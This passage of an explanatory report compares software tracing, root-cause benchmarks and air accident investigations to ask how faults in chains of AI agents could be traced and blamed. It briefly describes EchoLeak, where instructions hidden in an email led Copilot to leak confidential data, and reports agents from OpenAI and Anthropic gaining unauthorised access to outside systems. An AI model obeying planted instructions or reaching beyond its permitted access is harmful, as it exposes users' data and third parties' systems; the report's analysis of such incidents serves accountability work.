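Engineers at large internet companies have faced a similar problem for more than twenty years. Many big websites run on microservices, small programs that each do one job, such as checking stock or taking payments, and call each other over a network. One click can set off calls to dozens of them. If the page loads slowly or not at all, someone has to find the service at fault, even though different teams wrote the services and nobody knows them all in detail.

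Chains of software services are the nearest engineering precedent for chains of AI agents. In both, one program hands work to another, and a fault may appear far from where it began. Software engineers usually have much better records than the clinic, so their results suggest how much the clinic could gain from better records.

### What a distributed trace records

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google follows a request through its services. Dapper builds a trace of the request out of spans. Each span covers one piece of work, usually a call from one service to another, and contains a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. All the spans of one request share a trace identifier, like the one that A2A can pass along in its headers.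 A program can use the parent identifiers to arrange the spans into a tree that shows which service called which.

If B and C were two of Google's services, the trace of the vial order would include a span for C with B's span as its parent, which would show that B had passed the lookup on to C.

Dapper covers so much because almost all of Google's programs communicate through the same few software libraries. Google added the tracing code to those libraries, so most programmers didn't have to add it themselves. Sigelman and colleagues estimate that nearly every program in use could produce traces, but they couldn't measure the exact share because Dapper can't detect programs that produce no trace data.

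Tracing every request slowed Google's web search by about 16%, so Google's tracing system, Dapper, at first recorded only about one request in 1,024. That sample is enough to find a problem that affects thousands of searches, but it would probably miss a single bad order. Agents could record everything, because creating a span (the record of one step) took Dapper about 0.2 millionths of a second, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to answer.

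For privacy reasons, Dapper doesn't store the content of messages unless a programmer chooses to add some of it. A Dapper trace of the vial order would show that B called C, which the clinic can't see, and how long C took. It wouldn't include the text "10 mg/ml", which the clinic has.

### Working out the calls from timing alone

Seven years earlier, in *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes*, Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues (2003) had tried to manage without any help from the services. They wanted to help companies whose systems combined software from many vendors, some of them competitors, and who usually lacked the source code. They recorded only the time, sender and receiver of each message and, for one of their two methods, whether it was a call or a reply.

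That method, the nesting algorithm, looks for calls that happen inside other calls. If A calls B, and B calls C and gets an answer before replying to A, then A's call may have caused B's. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Match each call with its reply.
2. For each call, list all the earlier calls that could have caused it.
3. Choose the most likely one, based on which delays are most common in the whole recording.
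4. Join the calls into paths and count how often each path occurs.

The third step is necessary because busy systems handle many requests at once. Suppose A calls B at 0 and 10 milliseconds (ms), and B calls C at 30 and 40 ms, while both of A's calls are still open. Either of A's calls could have caused either of B's. The delay would be 30 or 40 ms for A's first call and 20 or 30 ms for its second. Only the 30 ms delay appears twice, so the algorithm pairs A's first call with B's first and A's second with B's second.

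The other method, the convolution algorithm, also works for systems such as email, where messages need no reply. Let s₁(t) be 1 if A sent B a message at time t and 0 if not, and let s₂(t) be the same for messages from B to C. In its simplest form, the algorithm calculates

R(d) = Σ s₁(t) × s₂(t + d), summed over all times t

for each possible delay d. R(d) counts how often B wrote to C exactly d after hearing from A. If B usually takes 30 ms to pass work on, R has a spike at 30 ms.

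Aguilera and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated web shop in which they had slowed one server by 200 ms. The convolution algorithm measured the extra delay as 200 ms and the nesting algorithm as about 184 ms. On two months of one researcher's email, the convolution algorithm found every common route, but 21–29% of what it reported was false. Ignoring routes with fewer than 100 messages removed nearly all of these errors.

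The methods also had clear weaknesses:

- The nesting algorithm made more mistakes when many requests overlapped or when delays varied a lot.
- It couldn't follow a call that B forwarded to C if C then replied directly to A.
- The convolution algorithm couldn't find rare events, and it needed almost two hours of computing for 500 seconds of messages.

Neither method was meant to diagnose wrong behaviour. Aguilera and colleagues' conference slides describe the goal as choosing "which black boxes to open".

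The clinic could not use these methods on its own because it sees only the messages between A and B. In the 2003 setting, the vendors were separate, but one company ran all their software and could record every message. *WAP5* (Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues) later extended the approach to widely distributed systems, but it still needs records of the messages between the parts. If B's operator let an auditor record when B sent and received messages, a spike could show that B regularly contacts C after an order arrives. But agents would be harder to analyse than web servers because their response times vary more.

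### From a slow page to a suspect

Root-cause analysis means finding the service where a fault began. Most methods follow the same basic steps, which we can apply to an order page that has become slow.

To detect an anomaly, a program compares current measurements with normal ones. If orders take 200 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 20 ms, a common rule is to raise an alert above 260 ms, which is three standard deviations over the average. An order that takes 900 ms would trigger an alert.

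The program needs a graph of which services can affect which others. Parent links show that the ordering service calls the stock service, which calls a database. Without these links, some methods infer a causal graph from the measurements, for example by testing whether changes in one service help predict later changes in another.

**Score the candidates.** A slow service makes everything that waits for it slow too, so total times are misleading. The ordering service takes 900 ms, but it spends 820 ms of this waiting for the stock service, so its own share is only 80 ms. The same subtraction works further down:

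| Service | Total time, normally | Total time, today | Own share, normally | Own share, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 200 ms | 900 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Stock | 120 ms | 820 ms | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Database | 60 ms | 760 ms | 60 ms | 760 ms |

If a service makes several calls at once, the program subtracts the time when at least one was running, so it doesn't count any waiting time twice.

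Engineers then rank the services. Only the database's own share has changed, so it goes to the top of the list. In larger systems, a method may instead simulate a random walk through the graph that favours services with unusual measurements, then rank the services by how often the walk visits them.

Even a correct ranking may not explain the fault. The database might be slow, for example, because another customer's requests were ahead in the queue. Sigelman and colleagues say that Dapper is good at finding the slow part of a system but not always enough to find the root cause. Dapper still improved greatly on intuition, since even Google's most experienced engineers "routinely guess wrong" about why a large system is slow.

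### How often the methods find the fault

*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark of 735 failures, with 15 fault-tracing methods to test on it. The researchers ran three demonstration systems with 12 to 64 services each: an online boutique, a sock shop and a railway booking site called Train Ticket. They created the failures by introducing 11 kinds of fault, including overloaded processors, lost network packets and programming errors.

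The first results cover 11 of the methods on 90 of the Train Ticket failures. TraceRCA, one of the better methods, ranked the faulty service first in 66% of cases and among the top three in 79%. For MicroRank, which also uses traces, the figures were only 16% and 37%. More data didn't always help. CIRCA ranked the faulty service first in 32% of cases when it used only measurements such as processor load, and in 6% when it also used logs and traces.

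A year later, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, showed that many of the older tests were too easy. They wrote a deliberately crude program, SimpleRCA, that counts the alerts for each service and picks the one with the most as the source of the fault. On 7 of 11 older datasets, it ranked the right service first more often than the advanced method they compared it with. It did so well because only the faulty service showed strong symptoms in 68% of the older failures, and symptoms were stronger elsewhere in just 14%.

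Fang and colleagues then planted 9,152 faults in a version of Train Ticket with 50 services and much more varied traffic. In most cases nothing noticeable happened. They kept the 1,430 faults that caused failures or delays for users, and tested 11 published methods and SimpleRCA on them:

| Method | Ranked first, older Train Ticket tests | Ranked first, new test | In top five, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
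| MicroRCA | – | 37% | 64% |
| BARO | 50–67% | 36% | 58% |
| SimpleRCA | 80–93% | 28% | 80% |
| Eadro | 99% | 16% | 16% |
| Nezha | 87% | 4% | 8% |

The published methods averaged 21%, and MicroRCA was the best at 37%. Picking one of 50 services at random would be right 2% of the time, so these methods can still save an engineer a lot of searching. But they are wrong too often to settle a dispute about money, even with much better records than the clinic has. The new test also uses a single application with planted faults, so the scores may differ for failures in real businesses.

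In the 262 hardest cases, the researchers found several reasons for the errors. Some methods were too slow, and one needed 15 minutes to analyse eight minutes of data. Others lacked data from the failed component or received contradictory data, such as an error in a log next to a status of "success". Some relied on assumptions that were false in these cases. Nezha, for example, is designed on the assumption that a fault produces more events, so when a service crashed and stopped producing events, Nezha treated this as normal operation.

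### Language models as diagnosticians

OpenRCA tests whether language models can trace faults to their causes. According to *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), OpenRCA contains 335 failures from systems at a telecoms company, a bank and an online market. The model has to search many gigabytes of measurements, logs and traces to find the cause. *DataTrace* (November 2026) reported that even strong models solve well under half of the cases.

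*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own agent often failed to examine all the files and tended to blame the first anomaly it found. It could therefore miss the cause even when the data contained it.

The records may not reveal the cause of some failures. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* describes a failure in a bank's software that the benchmark officially attributes to high memory use on a particular database, although the data don't show the problem starting. Traversal is a vendor in this field and has an interest in criticising the benchmark, but its example is specific enough for others to check. If Traversal is right, the record can't show whether that fault occurred, and a model could get the official answer only by guessing.

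A benchmark that marks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. For OpenRCA 2.0, Fang, Yang and colleagues therefore labelled the whole path from the fault to the symptoms in 500 failures. They knew which fault had been planted in each case, so they could trace its effects forwards instead of reasoning backwards from the symptoms. DataTrace reports that many of the correct answers on this benchmark were ungrounded, meaning that the model named the right cause without supporting evidence. An investigator who uses a model to read logs should ask it for the steps between cause and symptom, and check them, before relying on the cause it names.

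### Why a wrong answer sets off no alarm

Parent links and timing carry over well to chains of agents. If every agent reported its spans, the clinic would know that C took part, what order the steps happened in and how long each one took. It could then detect undisclosed sub-delegation and narrow the search for the error's origin.

It would not reveal the wrong strength. Most of the methods above start from an anomaly such as a delay, a crash or an error message, and the vial order had none. B replied promptly, in good English, and reported the Task as COMPLETED. Subtraction, as used in the latency example, doesn't work here either. An engineer can separate each service's share of a delay because delays add up along a chain, but B repeated C's "10 mg/ml" unchanged.

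Comparing a record with past ones may not reveal a fault. If a database normally takes 60 ms to respond, 760 ms is suspicious whoever sent the request. But a distributor may sell 10 mg/ml vials every day, so an order for them would look normal even though that concentration is wrong only for this clinic.

Ordinary software can also return wrong values, and most fault-tracing methods did poorly on this type of fault in Fang and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark probably understates the difficulty, because the researchers kept only faults that led to failed requests or delays. They would have left out a fault that booked a passenger on the wrong train without a failed request or delay.

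Better instrumentation could close part of this gap. In *LLMRCA*, Tan, He and colleagues studied an application that retrieves documents and gives them to a language model. They added information about the model's context to its logs and traces, then used a neural network to look for requests that differed from normal ones. For one type of request, their method ranked the cause of a poor answer first 93% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one application that the researchers had built and could observe completely.

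For the vial order, the agents could attach the drug, strength and quantity to every span, as Google's programmers attach notes to spans in Dapper. A simple program could then raise an alarm as soon as C returned 10 mg/ml for an order that required 1 mg/ml. But the program would need the required strength for comparison, and "the usual strength" doesn't specify a number.

### Where the trace stops

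Google could put tracing into nearly all its programs because it owned them, but the clinic can put it only into A. If B's operator reports nothing, the clinic sees one long span for B and can't tell whether B was working, waiting for C or waiting in a queue.

Engineers sometimes lack traces even from their own company's services. *TORAI*, a method designed for this situation, combines several kinds of data and did better than earlier methods in tests where some traces were missing. This is possible because a company usually has other information about the services that don't report traces, such as their processor load, whereas the clinic has no other information about C.

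The technology to close this gap mostly exists, but the companies have to agree to use it. They may be reluctant, because traces and logs can contain secrets. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose cloud failures, tested only models that a company can run itself, on the grounds that such data should stay in-house.

Dapper suggests a compromise in which B's operator could share the identifiers, parent links and times of its spans but keep the contents private. The clinic would learn that another company had taken part, and could then ask for that company's records. If the operator didn't want to name its supplier, it could use a code name and reveal the real name only in a dispute. The clinic would still have to trust B to report every call, unless C also sent its spans to a shared store.

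If the companies collect spans by returning the trace along with the answer, as A2A's traceability extension does, the trace can be incomplete. Some programs reply before all their own calls have finished, which is partly why Sigelman and colleagues decided against this method for Dapper. If B confirmed the order and called C a minute later, the trace would not include that call.

### What engineers can do in their own systems

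An engineer who suspects the stock service can read its code. They can also restart it or go back to last week's version, and see whether the problem disappears. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, include the steps after diagnosis in the job: choosing a repair, applying it to the right component and verifying that the system has recovered. If it hasn't, the diagnosis may have been wrong.

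Engineers can also introduce faults on purpose. Fang and colleagues knew the cause of every failure because they had planted the faults, and they reinstalled the whole system after each experiment so that it wouldn't affect the next. A company can do the same with a copy of its own system to learn what each fault looks like before it affects a customer.

The clinic can do none of this to B or C without permission, and more detailed traces wouldn't change that. A contract could require B's operator to provide a test copy of B, where the clinic could put a wrong strength in the catalogue and check whether B detected the error. Such tests would show how B handles known faults, but they might miss the one that affected the vial order.

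B's engineers would also have a harder job than those who maintain an ordinary stock service. They can read the code that gives B its tools and instructions, but the decision to write "10" may have come from the language model. If it did, there is no line of code they could correct.

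## What accident investigators need besides the flight recorder

Air accident investigators often start with a wrecked aircraft and a dead crew, so, like the clinic, they can't rerun the event. They usually have a far more detailed record than the clinic does, but they still have to look elsewhere for much of the explanation.

A large airliner carries two kinds of recorder. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as airspeed, altitude, engine thrust and the positions of controls and switches. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the pilots said to each other and over the radio, along with alarms and other sounds. Both overwrite their oldest data when full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) says a flight data recording usually covers 17 to 25 hours. Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours.

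The flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder together capture inputs, outputs and much of the aircraft's internal state, but they capture the pilots' reasons only if a pilot said them aloud.

### How an investigation under Annex 13 works

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating accidents. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. Its investigators must have unhampered access to the wreckage, the recorders and the air traffic control records. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. These countries must also supply relevant information on request, so an investigator in Indonesia can obtain design files from Seattle. Annex 13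 is addressed to governments, so the power to compel a company or a witness comes from each country's own law.

Each kind of evidence fills a different gap in the recordings:

- Wreckage can show whether a part broke before the impact or because of it.
- Maintenance records show who replaced a part and which faults earlier crews reported.
- Medical records can show that a pilot was ill.
- Design documents state what a system was meant to do, so investigators can distinguish a broken system from one that worked as planned.
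- Interviews cover matters that no instrument measures, such as what the crew had learned in training.
- In simulator trials, other pilots face the same failure. This is much like giving A's instruction to 20 delegates.

According to Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This rule also helps investigators, because people speak more openly if their answers won't be used to punish them. However, Annex 13 allows a country's authorities to release recordings if they decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations, so the protection is weaker than Winfield and colleagues suggest when they write that investigators' information may be used only for safety. After a Scottish court ordered the release of a helicopter's recordings, Marshall, a vice president of the Flight Safety Foundation, called using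 recordings for purposes other than safety "anathema" to the principles of safety investigation.

### Air India 171: a recorded action without a reason

On 12 June 2025, a Boeing 787 operating as Air India Flight 171 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. According to the preliminary report that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a month later, both fuel control switches went from RUN to CUTOFF about three seconds after liftoff, and the engines then lost thrust. Lazar (2026), in *Remembering AI-171*, quotes the report's only line on the pilots' exchange about the fuel, in which one asks the other why he cut it off and the other replies that he didn't. Lazar, who knew the captain, objects that this line is a summary and not a transcript.

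Several explanations fit these recordings. A pilot may have moved the switches on purpose or by mistake, or a fault may have changed the electrical signal that the recorder stores. The denial doesn't show which happened, since a pilot who hadn't touched the switches, one who had moved them without realising, and one who didn't want to admit moving them would all say the same thing.

The AAIB therefore examined the fuel control switches themselves, which have a locking mechanism that should prevent accidental movement. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported in July that investigators had found no abnormality in the mechanism. That makes a slip less likely but leaves other possibilities open. The manufacturer was still examining the thrust control module, the larger unit that contains the switches.

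The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) describes a court filing from that month, which shows what else the investigators wanted. They had interviewed pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and crew members who had flown with the two men. They had also conducted a "psychological autopsy", which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind, though the filing didn't say whose. They were still assessing organisational factors and waiting for an analysis of data from an engine monitoring unit.

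People had drawn conclusions from the voice recording long before this. Reuters reported in 2025 that US officials, in an early assessment, thought the recording supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel. The AAIB said at the time that it was too early for definite conclusions. It later told the court that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive".

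The Indian government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the final report was two to three weeks away (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). The AAIB had missed its October target, and Annex 13 asks for a final report within 12 months where possible. When James wrote on 21 November, there was still no official cause, almost a year and a half after investigators learned that the switches had moved.

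### Germanwings 9525: an explanation from outside the aircraft

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The recorders quickly showed who was responsible. After the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot, now alone, changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The voice recorder picked up knocking, calls to open the door and the co-pilot's breathing.

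Investigators needed medical files to explain why a man in his condition was flying an airliner. According to the final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA, the co-pilot had suffered from depression years earlier, and a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Nobody had told the airline or the aviation authority. German rules didn't make clear when a doctor may break confidentiality to protect the public, and the co-pilot risked losing his licence and his income if he reported himself unfit.

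The BEA could then recommend changes to the rules on confidentiality and to the support for pilots who lose their licence. A better flight recorder would not have led to either recommendation. However, the co-pilot's relatives and private doctors used their right to refuse interviews, and the BEA could not establish an unambiguous psychiatric diagnosis.

The misfiled note in B's memory would be a similar case, since it came from an earlier job for another customer.

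### Lion Air 610: an explanation in the design files

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its data recorder showed automatic commands pushing the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. It also showed that the left sensor measuring the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air read about 21 degrees higher than the right one.

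The commands to lower the plane's nose came from a program called MCAS, which was supposed to issue them when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. A sensor gave MCAS a false reading of that angle, and the program responded as designed. To find out why one bad sensor could bring down an airliner, investigators had to read Boeing's design and certification documents.

The final report from Indonesia's transport safety committee described several decisions that had made this possible. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that when Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, its test pilots faced the unwanted nose-down movement without the several alarms that a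 faulty sensor would also set off, all of which the Lion Air crew faced at once.

Maintenance records also helped explain the accident. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor before Lion Air fitted it, and the crew of the previous flight had experienced the same trouble but left important symptoms out of the aircraft's log.

The equivalent of MCAS in the vial order would be the system prompt that tells B to choose the version with the most stock. A complete log of B's actions would show B following the instruction. The investigator would still need the operator's design notes and test results to learn why anyone had thought the instruction safe for drugs.

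### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed giving robots and other autonomous systems a version of the flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a later draft standard, adds the robot's control decisions to the record.

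*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) goes further and predicts that a record of the robot's internal reasoning will reveal "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that follows explicit ethical rules, because the record can list which rule applied and what conclusion followed. The prediction is much too optimistic for an agent built on a language model, because the agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer.

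In their 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional accident in which the black box explains only part of what happened. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The black box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's hub and that its sensors were producing bad data, but not what damaged the sensors. The investigators work that out after interviewing the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, as the housing complex required.

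They then draw a graph in which each event points to its causes and apply the but-for test to each link. The graph shows that Rose's alarm bracelet would have failed even if she had remembered to wear it, because it too relied on the hub.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical accident that the group also staged to test the approach. Volunteers acted out a day in a warehouse where one worker, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton that helped him lift boxes. Two other volunteers, who didn't know the plot, investigated. The black box was supposed to record 12 values every second, including the electrical activity of Paul's muscles, but a fault on the day stopped it recording the muscle data.

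Paul first got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed him, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle data. Later, Paul was hurt when the exoskeleton stopped working while he was lifting a box. Every value in the log had dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the power had failed. They were lucky that the failure was so simple. In a real case, they would also have had to consider whether the recorder had stopped while the exoskeleton kept working, and they would still have wanted to know why the power failed.

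### What an investigator of AI agents would ask for

The most detailed list for software agents is in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are part of the agent wherever it works, such as its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague instruction, a broken tool or a false web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the cognitive terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

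An incident can involve all three. In the vial order, the prompt about stock would be a system factor, the phrase "the usual strength" would be a contextual factor, and B's failure to detect that the phrase was ambiguous would be an error of understanding.

For each group, they list the information that could confirm or exclude it. The table compares the main items with their nearest equivalents in aviation and with the clinic's record:

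| Information needed | Nearest equivalent in aviation | In the clinic's boundary record? |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction and agent's reply | Radio messages | Yes, for the exchange between A and B |
| Times and identifiers | Recorder and radio timestamps | Yes, for the same messages |
| System prompt | Airline's operating procedures | No |
| Outside information the agent read | Charts and weather reports | No |
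| Model's written reasoning | Cockpit voice recording | No |
| Scaffolding logs | Flight data on automatic systems | No |
| Tool versions, actions, errors and state | Instrument and maintenance records | No |
| Exact model version, settings and random seed | Aircraft's configuration on the day | No |
| Design documents and change logs | Design and certification files | No |
| Access to the system for reruns | Simulator | No |

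Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to make a similar list for security incidents in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. They add everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the messages between agents, and who delegated what to whom and with whose permissions. They point out that without the delegation records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the problem came from the original request, the delegate's data, a malicious delegate or tool, or faulty communication.

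EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft has since fixed, shows why investigators need this information. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and Copilot would reveal confidential data when it processed them. Ezell and colleagues note that the public accounts describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults might need different fixes, and outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft fixed the right one.

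Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain only the less sensitive parts of this material, and that the agent's developer and operator keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. But investigators would have to ask before the records are deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If the clinic discovered the wrong strength after six weeks, the model's provider might have no record of the exchange.

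### Closer to a radio transcript than a flight recorder

A boundary record is more like a transcript of the radio messages between pilots and air traffic control than a flight recorder. The transcript gives the words, sender and time of each message, but not what else happened in the cockpit. In the Air India crash, one of the pilots sent a mayday call, and the controller asked for the call sign but got no answer. Investigators could not have learned from those messages alone that the fuel switches had moved.

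Investigators can still use the transcript to show that a controller gave a wrong instruction, or that a pilot read back the wrong altitude and nobody corrected it. The clinic's record can likewise show A's missing figure and B's plain "10 mg/ml".

Controllers also have an advantage over the clinic because radar measures the aircraft's position independently of what the pilots report. The clinic has only B's reports until the vials arrive.

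### What makes aircraft easier to investigate

The physics of flight is well understood, so an investigator can use the recorded weight, thrust and speed to calculate how the aircraft should have climbed, and compare this with how it did climb. A false reading can often be spotted because it doesn't fit the others. Investigators have no comparable equations for language models, so they can't calculate B's reply from its inputs, and a small change in wording may alter that reply. Replay is the nearest substitute, if the operator has saved enough to make it work.

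Aircraft of one type also share a design, so a finding about one can protect the rest. After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators grounded the type around the world, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors. Thousands of agents may likewise run on the same model, but each operator adds its own prompt, memory and tools, and may change them at any time. A fault in the model could affect all of these agents, while the misfiled note would affect only B.

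The third advantage of national accident investigators is their legal power to make an airline answer questions. B's operator can refuse to answer the clinic's questions, at least until a court intervenes.

Routine aviation investigations don't fill this gap either. Winfield and colleagues point out that most investigations are small ones that airlines carry out themselves, often into near misses. These take days or weeks and usually stay within one organisation. B's operator could easily set up something similar, but it would have no right to C's records. A chain of agents requires investigators who can follow a problem from one company to the next, as national bodies can.

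### Whether an AI investigation body could have the same powers

A law could fully provide only one of these three advantages, the legal powers. It could let investigators enter companies' premises, interview staff, rerun an agent under supervision, and order companies to preserve logs and model versions. It could also protect what people tell investigators and keep investigations separate from lawsuits. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's rules for reporting aviation incidents as evidence that people can be required to report incidents and still be treated fairly when they do.

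A law could secure some of the benefits of a shared design. If it required every incident report to name the exact model version, investigators could find other agents that run on that version and warn their operators. No law can provide an equivalent of the physics that crash investigators rely on, but requiring agents to be kept in a state that allows reruns would help.

No public body seems to have this full set of powers for AI agents yet. Transport investigators cover some cases, such as the crashes of Tesla and Uber vehicles with automated driving that the NTSB investigated, but a wrong vial order would be outside their remit. When an incident involves only software, the company concerned is often left to investigate it. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic recently gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and the accounts that Pustozerova and colleagues cite came from the companies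 themselves. Those accounts may well be honest, but in aviation the manufacturer advises the investigation and doesn't lead it.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, usually to national market surveillance authorities. But these authorities also enforce the law, so a company that reports an incident may be giving them evidence against itself. The EU has postponed the act's other requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. These include keeping logs for at least six months, but the act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short when somebody has gradually tampered with an agent's memory. It could also be too short for the hospital's misfiled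 note, and an agent that orders supplies may not count as high-risk at all.

Until such a body exists, the clinic and the distributor could write some of its powers into their contract. They could name a neutral investigator in advance, agree to freeze all logs and agent states as soon as either side reports harm, and give the investigator access to both companies' systems. These terms would not bind C's operator unless the distributor had also put them into its contract with that operator.

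## Knowing who did it and knowing why it happened

A neutral investigator working for the clinic and the distributor would need to find out whose agent got the strength wrong and why. Aviation largely separates these two jobs, because crash investigators look for causes and courts decide who pays.

Once the clinic has attributed the confirmation to the distributor's agent, it can ask the distributor for an answer, claim damages or stop buying from it. Explanation lets somebody prevent the next error, and it also affects how much blame is fair. If B's operator had ignored three complaints about mixed-up customer notes, most people would judge it more harshly than if nobody had complained.

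Either kind of knowledge can exist without the other. Suppose B signed the confirmation of 10 mg/ml, and B's operator overwrote B's memory the same night. Nobody doubts that B sent the message, and the distributor may well have to pay. But nobody can say what went wrong, so the distributor doesn't know what to repair.

Suppose a distributor's website shows "10 mg/ml" in grey as an example in an empty box, and orders for this strength start to arrive from customers who didn't want it. Engineers reproduce the error within an hour. A popular model treats the example as a value someone has already filled in, and deleting the example ends the problem. But the orders came through a shared guest login, and thousands of companies run agents on that model, so the distributor never learns whose agents placed them.

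### Three senses of being responsible

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability, which links an outcome to whoever brought it about, from accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains that Watson's accountability needs a social setting in which people demand certain conduct from each other and object when they don't get it. *Holding others responsible* quotes his short version, that someone "is responsible to others for something". A boundary record can often identify that someone and part of what they are responsible for, but what the parties owe to others comes from contracts, laws and customs.

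Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that a complete theory of responsibility needs answerability as well as attributability and accountability. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people evaluate someone's character when assessing attributability, their judgement when assessing answerability, and their regard for others when assessing accountability. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another.

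Shoemaker's theory is about people, but we can ask similar questions about a company. Was letting an agent guess typical of how the distributor does business? Can the distributor defend its decision to let B guess? Did it care enough about the patients who would receive the drugs? We can't answer any of these questions from a log showing that B's key signed the order. An investigator would need to know why B guessed and what the distributor knew when it set up B.

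### Giving an account to somebody who can demand one

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose a penalty. Attribution shows the forum whom to question, and that actor then owes the forum an explanation.

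In August 2026, for example, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The clinic has no such power over the distributor unless their contract or a court grants it.

The actor who has to answer for a harm need not be the one who caused it. Cooper and colleagues note that that actor may be someone with the money to pay, the ability to explain or a senior position. The distributor could be the right company to question even if C made the mistake, because the distributor chose C and can ask for C's records.

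Explanations also take time and money. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) find that people generally expect an explanation under three conditions: the decision affected someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect an error. The vial order meets all three. But when the operator builds the agent, it has to decide what to save, long before anyone has reason to suspect an error in a particular order.

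Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as an account that lets an observer judge how much a particular input influenced the result. They argue that an observer can often judge this without looking inside the system, by changing one input and seeing whether the output changes. That would reduce the conflict with trade secrets. The clinic could test its own wording this way, but it can't change the notes in B's memory.

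### Checking the procedure without seeing inside

A company can sometimes prove that it followed the rules without revealing how its system works, as Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). It can use cryptography to commit to a decision procedure in advance and later prove that it applied that procedure.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people can accept a lottery as fair because it followed a known process, even though nobody can fully explain the numbers it produced. They add that such guarantees need a very cleanly specified setting, which the real world often doesn't provide.

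A proof of this kind could show that B used the approved system prompt, consulted the clinic's order history and waited for a person's approval. This would help settle a dispute about whether the distributor kept its promises. It would not show that B read the order history correctly, because B could follow every approved step and still write the wrong number.

### Many hands

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. She started from the idea that people deserve blame for harm they cause through faulty actions. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, think that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers. Each could come up in the vial order:

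| Barrier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Hides who caused the harm | The clinic, the distributor, C's operator and the catalogue's publisher all contributed |
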